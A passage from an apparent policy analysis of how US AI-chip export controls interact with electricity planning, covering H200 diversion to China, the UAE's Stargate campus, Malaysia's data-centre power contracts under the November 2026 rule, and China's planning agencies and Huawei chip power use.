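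In March 2026, with Chinese approval for H200 imports stalled, Nvidia reportedly moved its capacity at TSMC from H200s to Vera Rubin chips, for which it had firm American orders. This is a partial test of how separate the two supply chains are, because Nvidia would have gained little from the move if they were as separate as Howell suggests.

However, the reports do not establish how many Vera Rubin chips the change produced, or how soon. Nvidia restarted H200 production within weeks, after China approved some imports, which is too little time to convert a chip factory and then convert it back. Nvidia may mainly have reassigned future production slots. That would still count as diversion under IFP's definition, since the slots were scarce and went to American orders. But it would not show that stopping production of 100,000 H200s would quickly yield any particular number of newer chips.

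This evidence does not refute Howell's broader argument. He thinks officials should not use export controls, which began as a narrow security measure, to direct what a private company makes and for whom. American agencies once regulated prices and operations in transport and telecommunications, but largely stopped from the 1970s onward because markets did better. On this view, the H200 rule is already bad policy, and adding an electricity test would make it worse.

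The comparison works better for chips than for power. Nvidia can raise its prices or choose its customers when chips are scarce, but a data centre usually can't outbid its neighbours for a place in the grid connection queue. Utilities and regulators already allocate those places, and giving them better information about chip exports would not require anyone to direct Nvidia's production.

### What reached China

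The licences were a poor guide to exports, mainly because the Chinese government restricted imports. In January, according to CSIS, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering them. It later let a few companies import some, but used informal guidance to push buyers towards Chinese chips. The American government also takes 25% of each sale through a tariff, which gives Nvidia another reason to prefer customers at home.

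Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers by May, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware), but each purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences.

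By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s out of a licensed allowance of up to 100,000 per company. A forecast based on the licences would have put their combined power demand at 274 MW, but the delivered chips needed about 27 MW. The remaining 180,000 chips would need about 247 MW. Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland and directed the companies to Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware reports cannot power them.

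Late that month Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia then reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data centre revenue. At the reported price of $27,000 each, those sales would equal about 89,000 H200s, which would need 122 MW. This estimate is rough because the sales may include other equipment.

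Nvidia announced in mid-November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). American policy had hardly changed since January, but within a single PJM annual forecast cycle, production had started, stopped and restarted, and deliveries had begun and ended.

### From a shortage of power to a shortage of chips

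Diversion reduces American computing only if chips are scarcer than powered sites. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argues that power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tighter one in 2026.

CNAS relies heavily on what executives have said. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, his colleague Brad Lightcap said the bottleneck was memory and had been power in the past. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, so the bottleneck also depends on what each company has already bought.

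AI companies have a reason to complain about chip supply, since they want suppliers to build more factories. The most useful statement may be from C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, who said in January that wafer supply, not electricity, was limiting the company's customers. TSMC's factories would sit idle if those customers couldn't power their chips, so Wei had good reason to check that they had enough electricity before spending billions on expansion.

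Prices offer some independent evidence. CNAS points out that Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost more to rent in early 2026 than it had several years earlier. But a shortage of either chips or power could raise rents, because the rental price covers both. IFP notes that some customers reportedly offered double the usual price for TSMC's wafers. This is better evidence of a chip shortage, because companies would be unlikely to make such offers if they lacked the power to run the chips.

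Expected power shortages can also cause chip shortages, because companies order fewer chips and manufacturers then have less reason to expand. TSMC and the main memory suppliers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and new factories take years to build. Some of the 2026 chip shortage may therefore result from earlier doubts about demand, including doubts that there would be enough power to run the chips.

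According to CNAS, executives who call chips a tighter constraint than power are counting the data centres they can use in allied countries. If Washington restricted exports to those countries, companies would have to install more chips at home and could run out of powered sites again. A strict version of the Biden administration's limits might have had this effect. CNAS therefore favours exporting freely to allies while blocking sales to China.

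The evidence on whether chips were still scarce in late 2026 is mixed. Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027, which suggests they were. But supply was growing fast. Nvidia's data centre revenue for the third quarter was 110% higher than a year before, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that the new generation sold strongly in its first quarter. Higher prices could explain part of the growth, and the figures are global. Even so, grids cannot usually add capacity that fast, so power may become the tighter limit again.

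Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 unsold H200s in August, enough to draw 685 MW. If chips of every kind had been scarce and powered sites plentiful, American companies would probably have bought them. Perhaps Nvidia was keeping them for China at a price Americans would not pay. Or perhaps the newest chips were scarce, while powered sites were too valuable to fill with old ones. In that case, the supply of new chips and the supply of powered sites were both limiting American computing.

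The size of the stock is uncertain. IFP estimated it at up to 950,000 in March by assuming that Nvidia had sold none of the H200s it had at the end of 2025 or made since. If both figures are right, around 450,000 chips left the stock in five months, and very few went to China. Some may have gone to American customers, which would weaken the argument that there was no domestic demand for them.

### How many megawatts an H200 export could delay

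IFP's ratio can be turned into electricity. For 100,000 newly made H200s, the calculation starts with

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 delayed B200s.

The B200 has a rating of about 1,000 watts, between the H200's 700 and the GB300's 1,400. Its facility power should therefore be somewhere between their 1.37 and 2.12 kW. Assuming 1.7 kW,

75,000 × 1.7 kW = 127.5 MW

of American demand would arrive late. Using the H200's and GB300's facility power instead gives a range of 103 to 159 MW. The exported H200s would need 137 MW in China, so about as much load appears there as the United States loses for the time being.

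That result depends on American companies having powered sites ready for the B200s. The table shows how much it changes in other cases.

| 100,000 H200s exported | B200s delayed | American load delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Newly made, chips scarce | 75,000 | 128 MW |
| Newly made, chips scarce, a quarter of the B200s meant for other countries | 75,000 | 96 MW |
| Newly made, power scarce | 75,000 | Close to zero |
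| From stock no American buyer wanted | None | Zero |
| From stock American buyers wanted and could power | None | 137 MW |

When power is scarce, the 75,000 B200s would have gone into storage with other chips, and the grid would have served the same load either way. The effect on computing is close to zero but not exactly zero, because a few companies may still have data halls with power but not enough chips. Computing could also fall slightly if an operator's B200s are late and it fills the site with less efficient chips instead.

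The memory in unsold H200s is already installed, so keeping those chips in the United States would not produce any more B200s. CNAS writes that every chip sent to a competitor such as China leaves one fewer for American companies. This is reasonable for new production during a chip shortage, but not for chips that Americans had declined to buy.

Even the largest plausible effect is modest for a regional grid. If Nvidia had filled the whole 787,500-chip allowance with new production, it could have delayed about 590,000 B200s, or 1 GW of data centre demand, while PJM's forecast includes 30 GW of data centre growth. And IFP estimated in March that Nvidia had enough H200s in stock to fill the allowance without making any more.

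The 250,000 H200s Nvidia did make could have delayed up to 319 MW of electricity demand. For a utility, that would mean one or two data center campuses opening late. The demand would still arrive once chip supply caught up, so cancelling a substation because of the delay would be a mistake.

### Priority for American buyers in Congress

Before BIS wrote its rule, members of Congress proposed the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The bill also had a fair-pricing provision, which IFP links to the risk that Chinese buyers could get chips at lower prices. Congress did not pass it. BIS then included a similar idea in its January 2026 H200 rule as a seller certification, which does not give American customers a right to buy.

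The AI OVERWATCH Act has got further. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, secured a place for it in the Senate's annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers were also trying to attach the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

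*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three chip export bills in the defence bill. The negotiated text released on 8 December contains them, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to hold final votes.

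The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while BIS would continue to consider H200s case by case. The ban would probably change American electricity demand very little, because BIS already refuses those sales by default. It would mainly stop an administration from approving them anyway.

The Chip Security Act could produce information that energy planners need. If exporters had to verify each chip's location, BIS would know which countries' grids were powering American chips. But the Act covers only exported chips, so an American utility would learn nothing from it about chips in its own area.

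A fixed ban would at least give planners a period when one part of export policy was unlikely to change. But the eighteen-month minimum is short for energy planning. A utility that ordered a large transformer on the day the ban began would probably still be waiting for it when the minimum period ended.

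## Importing countries that plan power for American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia are both building power supply for data centres that depend on American chips. The UAE negotiated directly with the US government for access to chips for one very large campus. In Malaysia, private developers chose the sites, many of them in the southern state of Johor. Most of these developers could import Nvidia chips without a US licence. The US government ended these licence-free imports in November 2026, after developers had already contracted for much of the electricity.

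### The Emirati agreement and its chips

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus, which will run on nuclear, solar and gas power, and operate it with several American companies. The plan reserves the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promised to tighten checks on their customers.

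The first 200 MW stage of G42's campus is part of Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will make up a fifth of the campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December 2026, builders had finished the two buildings for this stage and were about to test them. That was about 19 months after the announcement, close to the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for an Emirati data centre.

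The table shows how many GB300s each stage could power, using the lower and higher estimates of facility power from earlier.

| Stage | GB300s at 2.12 kW | GB300s at 3.4 kW |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 94,000 | 59,000 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 472,000 | 294,000 |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 2.36 million | 1.47 million |

In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42. That many GB300s would need 1.06 GW at the lower power figure, so imports at that rate would use all of the campus's power capacity in just under five years.

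In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which would need about 74 MW. That is 37% of the campus's first 200 MW and 1.5% of its full planned capacity. Microsoft has separate licences for its own Emirati data centres, so the national total is higher. Still, an Emirati planner who built for 500,000 chips a year would have had far more capacity than the licensed chips needed at that point.

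In March 2025 the UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, across AI, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. According to the White House, the May agreement added that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

If the UAE matched the whole campus with new construction, it would add 5 GW to American demand, equal to a sixth of the data centre growth that PJM forecasts for 2024 to 2030. But the words "invest in" and "finance" would allow it to add much less. In October 2025, for example, a group that included the Abu Dhabi fund MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company with more than 5 GW of operating and planned capacity. Such a purchase does not by itself add any load, and it is unclear whether Washington would count it towards the promise.

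### Who handles chips and power in Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, leads the work on chips. He chairs G42 and Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, and he spoke in the campus announcement as the council's chairman.

Other bodies plan the electricity supply. The Emirates Water and Electricity Company forecasts Abu Dhabi's demand and contracts with power plants to meet it. TAQA, the emirate's main utility, owns the transmission network, and the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company owns the nuclear plant at Barakah.

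These bodies are more closely linked than their American equivalents. In 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon also chaired ADQ, the state holding company that owned most of TAQA. He was therefore negotiating for chips while holding authority over the company that would have to connect them to the grid. An American export official has no such influence over an Ohio utility. But this kind of coordination depends on one person and leaves little public record of how anyone weighed the risks.

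Those risks are large for a country of this size. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Running constantly at 5 GW, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. No single American data centre would take close to that share of US demand.

Other Emirati customers could use some of the new power supply if the chips never came. For example, in January 2025, four months before the campus announcement, the state renewable energy company Masdar announced a plant with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, designed to deliver 1 GW day and night. The substations and cables inside the campus would be much harder to reuse.

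The plan now also faces a military threat. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Iran's armed forces later named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is redesigning the single campus as a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

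Spreading the same number of chips across more sites would change the work of grid planners. Replacing one 5 GW site with ten 500 MW sites would require ten connections, each dependent on the spare capacity of its local network. Some of those networks may already have room for 500 MW, though none would have room for 5 GW. But any lines built to bring 5 GW to the original site could end up partly unused.

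### Contracted power in Malaysia

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said in November 2026 that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Their current demand must be lower, because all of Peninsular Malaysia peaked at only about 20 GW in 2024. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) refers to 117 *approved* projects, so the figure probably includes unbuilt sites.

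Contracts with Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), are a better guide to the demand the grid has to meet. In mid-2025 TNB had agreed to supply data centres with roughly 6 GW, while the sites already connected were drawing well under 1 GW. Johor is the country's largest data centre hub, so much of this gap is there.

Such a gap is partly normal, because operators install servers over several years. Even with every server installed, 6 GW of contracts would produce only about 3 GW of demand if use were half of requested capacity, which is Berkeley Lab's ratio. But the gap also means that most of the contracted demand depended on chips that had not yet arrived.

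Malaysia has been adding supply quickly. TNB has promised to connect approved data centres within a year (The Star, *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid*, 2026). In late November the government assured the country that it would have enough electricity for the next two years despite the surge in demand (Zulkifli, *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*, 2026). The American rule had already come into force by then, so Malaysia's immediate worry may now be too little demand rather than too little power.

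Malaysia's trade and energy ministries both sit on a national data centre task force, which the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) leads with the Digital Ministry. MITI also controls exports, and in July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through the country. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that a buyer will misuse the goods.

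Malaysia's permit requirement covers AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. It was a response to American worries about smuggling, and TNB, the national electricity utility, cannot use it to find out how many chips will stay in the country. The trade ministry, MITI, could collect that number too, since its investment agency already deals with the data centre operators. A count of the chips expected at each site would help TNB judge which contracts were likely to turn into power demand.

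### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two separate licence requirements that affect Malaysia.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of smuggling. They don't need a licence if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as they report the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

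The other applies worldwide and depends on who uses the computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review these applications case by case. An operator also needs a licence if it later starts serving such a customer with chips it already has.

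Before the new rule, renting computing to a Chinese company was generally outside American export controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took this position on cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H200 could therefore rent one in Johor. Morrison Foerster warns, however, that the new rule's claims about the legal status of some of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

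BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). In H200s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s,

which need about 1 MW. With B200s it is about 330 chips and 0.6 MW. A Chinese tenant with even one percent of a 100 MW data centre would reach the limit. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer across several buildings either, because BIS adds up the computing of data centres that share work over a network.

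There is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Combining the two requirements gives the following results for new chips sent to Malaysia:

| Company receiving the chips | Main user | Licence because of the country | Licence because of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American or Malaysian company | No, but the exporter must report | No |
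| American | Chinese company training AI models | No, but the exporter must report | Yes, above 12 million TPP |
| Malaysian or Singaporean | American or Malaysian company | Yes | No |
| Malaysian or Singaporean | Chinese company training AI models | Yes | Yes, above 12 million TPP |
| Malaysian or Singaporean | Chinese company running a recommender system | Yes | No |

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Many technology exporters wait longer than that for a licence, so some operators will probably reach the deadline without an answer.

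The exclusion for American companies covers only the five named countries. The rule restores an older licence requirement for a group of countries that includes the UAE, so an American cloud company can send chips to its own data centre in Johor without a licence but still needs one for Abu Dhabi. The rule on Chinese users also applies to the UAE, but it should matter less there because the campus agreement already limits who can use the computing.

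### What happens when a tenant has to leave

By early December the documented effects in Malaysia were mostly financial. On 13 November, before the rule came out, banking executives quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. Lenders were reacting to a smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls. On 17 November, after the rule's contents became public, shares in the contractor MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during the day, according to *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

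The Malaysian government has not fought the rule. Johari told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify what it wanted, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, MITI had its investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve them.

There is much less evidence about the electricity itself. It comes mainly from one unnamed person in Shanghai, a former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, who told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". Operators may have contracted for large amounts of power early to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients. None of the reports describes an operator cancelling a power contract.

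The rest has to be inference. Suppose a non-American operator in Johor has contracted for 300 MW and promised half to a Chinese AI company. That 150 MW would be enough for about 71,000 GB300s. A third of those chips are already running, and the halls for the rest are empty.

1. The operator applies for a licence to keep serving the tenant. If BIS grants it, the running chips stay in use, though each new shipment still needs permission.
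2. If BIS refuses, the operator can rent the 50 MW of installed chips to someone else. Rental prices were high in 2026, so it would probably find a customer and TNB would see only a brief drop in demand.
3. The 100 MW of empty halls are harder to fill. An American cloud company could bring its own chips without a licence. A Malaysian or Japanese customer would have to wait for one, unless it rented from an American company.
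4. If no new tenant comes, the operator pays TNB whatever the contract requires for unused power.
5. If the operator cannot pay, TNB has to absorb the cost of the lines and substations or recover it from other customers.

The load most at risk is therefore the load that does not exist yet. This limits the harm to the grid, because TNB can still cancel or delay planned purchases of equipment it has not ordered. But planners will see no sudden fall in consumption to act on, because demand will still grow, only more slowly than the contracts implied.

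In mid-2025 TNB had contracts for at least 5 GW of data centre power that was not yet in use. If half of that disappeared, TNB would lose 2.5 GW of contracts, or about 1.25 GW of real demand at Berkeley Lab's ratio of use to capacity. That is 6% of Peninsular Malaysia's 2024 peak. TNB could absorb the loss within a few years of ordinary growth, though substations serving a single campus might stay idle for longer. This estimate shows only the rough scale, because it applies one person's guess about the whole region to Malaysian contracts that were more than a year old.

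Several things could reduce the loss. Data centres that run social media and e-commerce services for Chinese companies may fall under the recommender exemption. The United States was also the biggest source of foreign investment approved in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion across all sectors, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Johor could end up with more American tenants and fewer Chinese ones, with about the same electricity demand.

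Projects with weak finances are the least likely to make that switch. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions over financing and returns. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A developer that loses both its tenant and its bank loan may never build, and the power reserved for it could go to someone else.

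### Protection against unused grid investment

The UAE protects itself mainly by building in phases. Only 200 MW of the planned 5 GW of data centre capacity is complete, so if Washington stopped granting licences, 96% would still be unbuilt. Phasing protects data halls better than power supply, because a nuclear reactor or a major transmission line takes longer to build than the halls it serves, so planners have to commit to it before they know whether the next batch of chips will come.

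If the power goes unused, the Emirati state and companies close to it bear most of the loss, whichever of them signed the contract. A minimum payment from G42 to a state utility would move money between related companies without reducing the country's loss. A minimum payment would still be useful when the tenant is an American cloud company.

Malaysia has private developers, so contracts matter more there. Operators face a penalty if they don't use the power they contracted for, but the source in Shanghai said the expected profit from data centre customers could outweigh it. If so, the penalty compensates TNB for some of the unused capacity but doesn't stop developers from asking for too much power.

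How well a contract protects other customers depends on how long the payments last:

unrecovered cost = cost of dedicated equipment − deposit − payments collected

Suppose a substation and line cost RM400 million, and a data centre operator pays a deposit of RM40 million plus RM30 million a year towards them. If the operator goes bankrupt after five years, TNB has collected RM190 million and is still short by RM210 million, before interest. Doubling the deposit would reduce the gap by only RM40 million, but a rich parent company's guarantee of ten more years of payments would close it. TNB's ordinary security deposit covers about two months of electricity bills and is not meant to cover the cost of equipment left unused when a data centre is empty.

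Some Malaysian developers are considering their own power plants. Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply* describes a proposal for a campus in Selangor, and The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026) describes one for up to 1.3 GW of off-grid power in Pahang. Both are at the memorandum-of-understanding stage.

On-site generation reduces how much TNB has to strengthen the wider network. But TNB's generation subsidiary is a partner in both proposals, so the national utility could still lose money if the tenants never come. An off-grid plant would also have no other buyers. If the developers also connected it to the public grid, other customers could use the power, but the connection would bring back part of the cost the arrangement was meant to avoid.

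| | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing | 200 MW, then 1 GW, then 5 GW on one plan | Each developer sets its own pace |
| Payment for unused power | Matters less, since state-linked companies are on both sides | Penalty under the supply contract |
| Dedicated power plants | Nuclear, solar and gas planned for the campus | On-site plants under study in Selangor and Pahang |
| Who loses first | The Emirati state and its companies | The data centre operator, then TNB and its customers |

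Neither country appears to wait for an export licence before building the grid connection. TNB's promise to connect a site within a year would make waiting fairly easy, at least for local equipment. The developer could apply for its licence first, and TNB could order the last transformers once BIS had approved the chips. New power plants take too long to build for TNB to wait for licences, so it would still have to guess at total demand.

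### For and against exporting to partners with spare power

When power is scarcer than chips in the United States, a partner with working data centres can put the spare chips to use. An American cloud company can even use chips installed in Abu Dhabi or Johor, although this adds no training capacity within the United States.

The time saved may be smaller than supporters expect, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates for Emirati and American data centres differ by only two months. A company waiting in Virginia's queue would gain far more from sending chips to the UAE than one that could build in Texas. And if chips were a tighter constraint than power in 2026, as CNAS argues, filling the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi with GB300s would leave up to 200 MW of American sites without chips until more arrived.

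A second argument concerns influence. In Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*, Alexander Capri of the National University of Singapore describes American policy as an attempt to make other countries depend on American technology. A country that builds its grid, data centres and software around Nvidia chips would find it expensive to change supplier. The Commerce Department similarly says American companies can use the Abu Dhabi campus to serve nearly half the world's population.

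Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Tom's Hardware that the alternative to American AI chips is currently "no AI chips", rather than Chinese ones. If he is right, partner countries have no other supplier, and the United States can insist on strict conditions without losing the sale. This weakens the case for exporting quickly, but the American advantage may not last long if Chinese factories improve. A data centre approved in 2026 will need replacement chips in about 2031, when its owner could have more choice.

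The security case against exporting mostly concerns who ends up using the chips. McGuire calls diversion through third countries a real and large problem that the industry is not policing. *The New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian companies blacklisted with Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). In that case, the chips did not need to leave Malaysia for a Chinese company to use them. BIS argues that such access could help train models for weapons development and cyberattacks.

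Stricter conditions can deal with some of this. The November rule favours American owners and requires a licence for Chinese users, so BIS can keep allowing exports to Malaysia while checking both owners and users. But someone has to verify who is renting the computing, sometimes through several intermediaries, and a shell company can hide its parent. Power data would help a little, since a utility can tell whether a building reported to be half empty is drawing 100 MW, though not who is using the chips inside.

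Licence conditions also cannot protect data centres from missiles. Amazon's services from the two damaged Emirati data centres were still disrupted in September, six months after the attack. Chips in the Gulf may be safe from smugglers but unavailable in a crisis, when the United States might want them most. Smaller, fortified sites would reduce that risk but would probably cost more and take longer to build, offsetting part of the advantage of sending the chips there.

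Frequent changes in American policy also cause problems for partners. Before the November rule, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware about companies that could not tell whether a country they invested in would soon be under an embargo. Some held back, and others rushed to build before the rules changed. The rush is more dangerous for a utility such as TNB, because it leads to many power contracts with developers who already suspect that their chips may not arrive.

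## China: planning electricity around restricted chips

Unlike Malaysia and the UAE, China has to plan electricity for AI without Nvidia's best chips. Many of its data centres run on Chinese chips that need about twice as much electricity for the same computing. But its National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is involved in both chip imports and electricity planning, and no American agency has a comparable role.

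### Who decides on power and who decides on chips

The NDRC, China's central planning commission, drafts the five-year plans, leads planning for the main data centre hubs and has to approve each Chinese purchase of H200s. Two smaller bodies answer to it. The National Energy Administration (NEA) forecasts electricity demand and plans the power system, while the National Data Administration oversees the national network of computing centres. The NEA's head, Wang Hongzhi, also belongs to the NDRC's leadership group, according to *算电协同（上）* (Yang and Zhang, 2026).

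The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the Chinese chip industry and regulates telecoms networks. The Ministry of Commerce runs China's own export controls, such as those on rare earths. Neither ministry answers to the NDRC.

| Body | Electricity and data centre sites | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Five-year plans and national computing hubs | Approves purchases of H200s |
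| NEA, under the NDRC | Demand forecasts and power system plans | No known role |
| National Data Administration, under the NDRC | National computing network | No known role |
| Industry ministry | Policy for data centres and the networks between them | Industrial policy for Chinese chips |
| Commerce ministry | Did not sign the 2026 plan on AI and energy | Trade policy and export controls |
| Provinces and cities | Local sites and power discounts | Discounts only for Chinese chips, in some places |

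Ministries of equal rank cannot overrule each other. If they fail to agree, the ministry in charge refers the matter to the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Communist Party's leadership has final authority. The NDRC can therefore settle a dispute between its energy and data officials, but not one with the industry or commerce ministry. The State Council rarely publishes such decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether concerns about electricity have ever changed a decision about chips.

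### East Data, West Computing

In 2022 the government launched the East Data, West Computing programme. Most demand for computing is in the eastern cities, but much of the wind and solar power is in the west, where some of it goes unused for lack of transmission lines. The programme sends data west for processing because that is easier than moving the electricity east. Officials named eight hubs: the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu–Chongqing, plus Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the programme's target for national computing capacity in 2025 as 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second.

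The programme decided where data centres should go, but a joint policy for powering AI came much later. The government's 2025 plan on AI and energy covered how energy companies could use AI, for example to predict equipment failures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its introduction to the text that the plan did not address how to supply electricity for AI.

In April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the National Energy Administration, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). It proposes pilot AI sites of about 1 GW, built together with their own energy systems, according to Brokerage China's *利好来了，万亿赛道迎来大消息* (2026). The plan would also put data centres and direct connections to the internet backbone in areas rich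 in renewable energy, according to the translation in GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). Those connections matter because data centres far from users respond more slowly.

In June the NDRC and the NEA repeated the aim in their 2026–2030 energy plan, which calls for coordinating energy supply with the building of computing facilities (National Business Daily, *两部门：统筹能源资源配置与算力设施建设*, 2026).

Officials have also had to adjust their original plan for where data centres should go. Developers can train a model far from its users, but answering users' queries often needs a fast connection. Brokerage China reports that the NEA expects queries to become the main use of computing by 2030. The NEA's policy is therefore to plan smaller data centres alongside local power sources in the east, while large ones continue to go west.

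On 30 October 2026 the NEA forecast that computing would use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6% of national demand (China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026)). In 2025 it used 170 TWh, or 1.6%. Berkeley Lab's reference case for American data centres in 2030 is lower, at 649 TWh, but that is nearly 12% of American electricity because the American system is much smaller.

### The electricity penalty of Chinese chips

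Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Each chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system has 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips. The power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The computing figures are system power divided by power per teraflop. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second, here at 16-bit precision.

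| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| System power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Computing | About 299,000 teraflops | About 179,000 teraflops |
| Power per teraflop | 1.87 W | 0.81 W |

The Huawei system does more computing in total but uses 2.3 times as much power for each unit of it. To match a 100 MW cluster of GB200s, a Chinese operator would need

100 MW × 1.87 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 231 MW,

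or 131 MW extra.

Both systems date from the 2025 generation, but a rough comparison with Nvidia's GB300 gives a similar result. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. A GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s and, on Epoch AI's multipliers, draws about 2.4 kW before cooling, or just under 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The Huawei data centre therefore needs about 2.2 times as much power for the same computing capacity.

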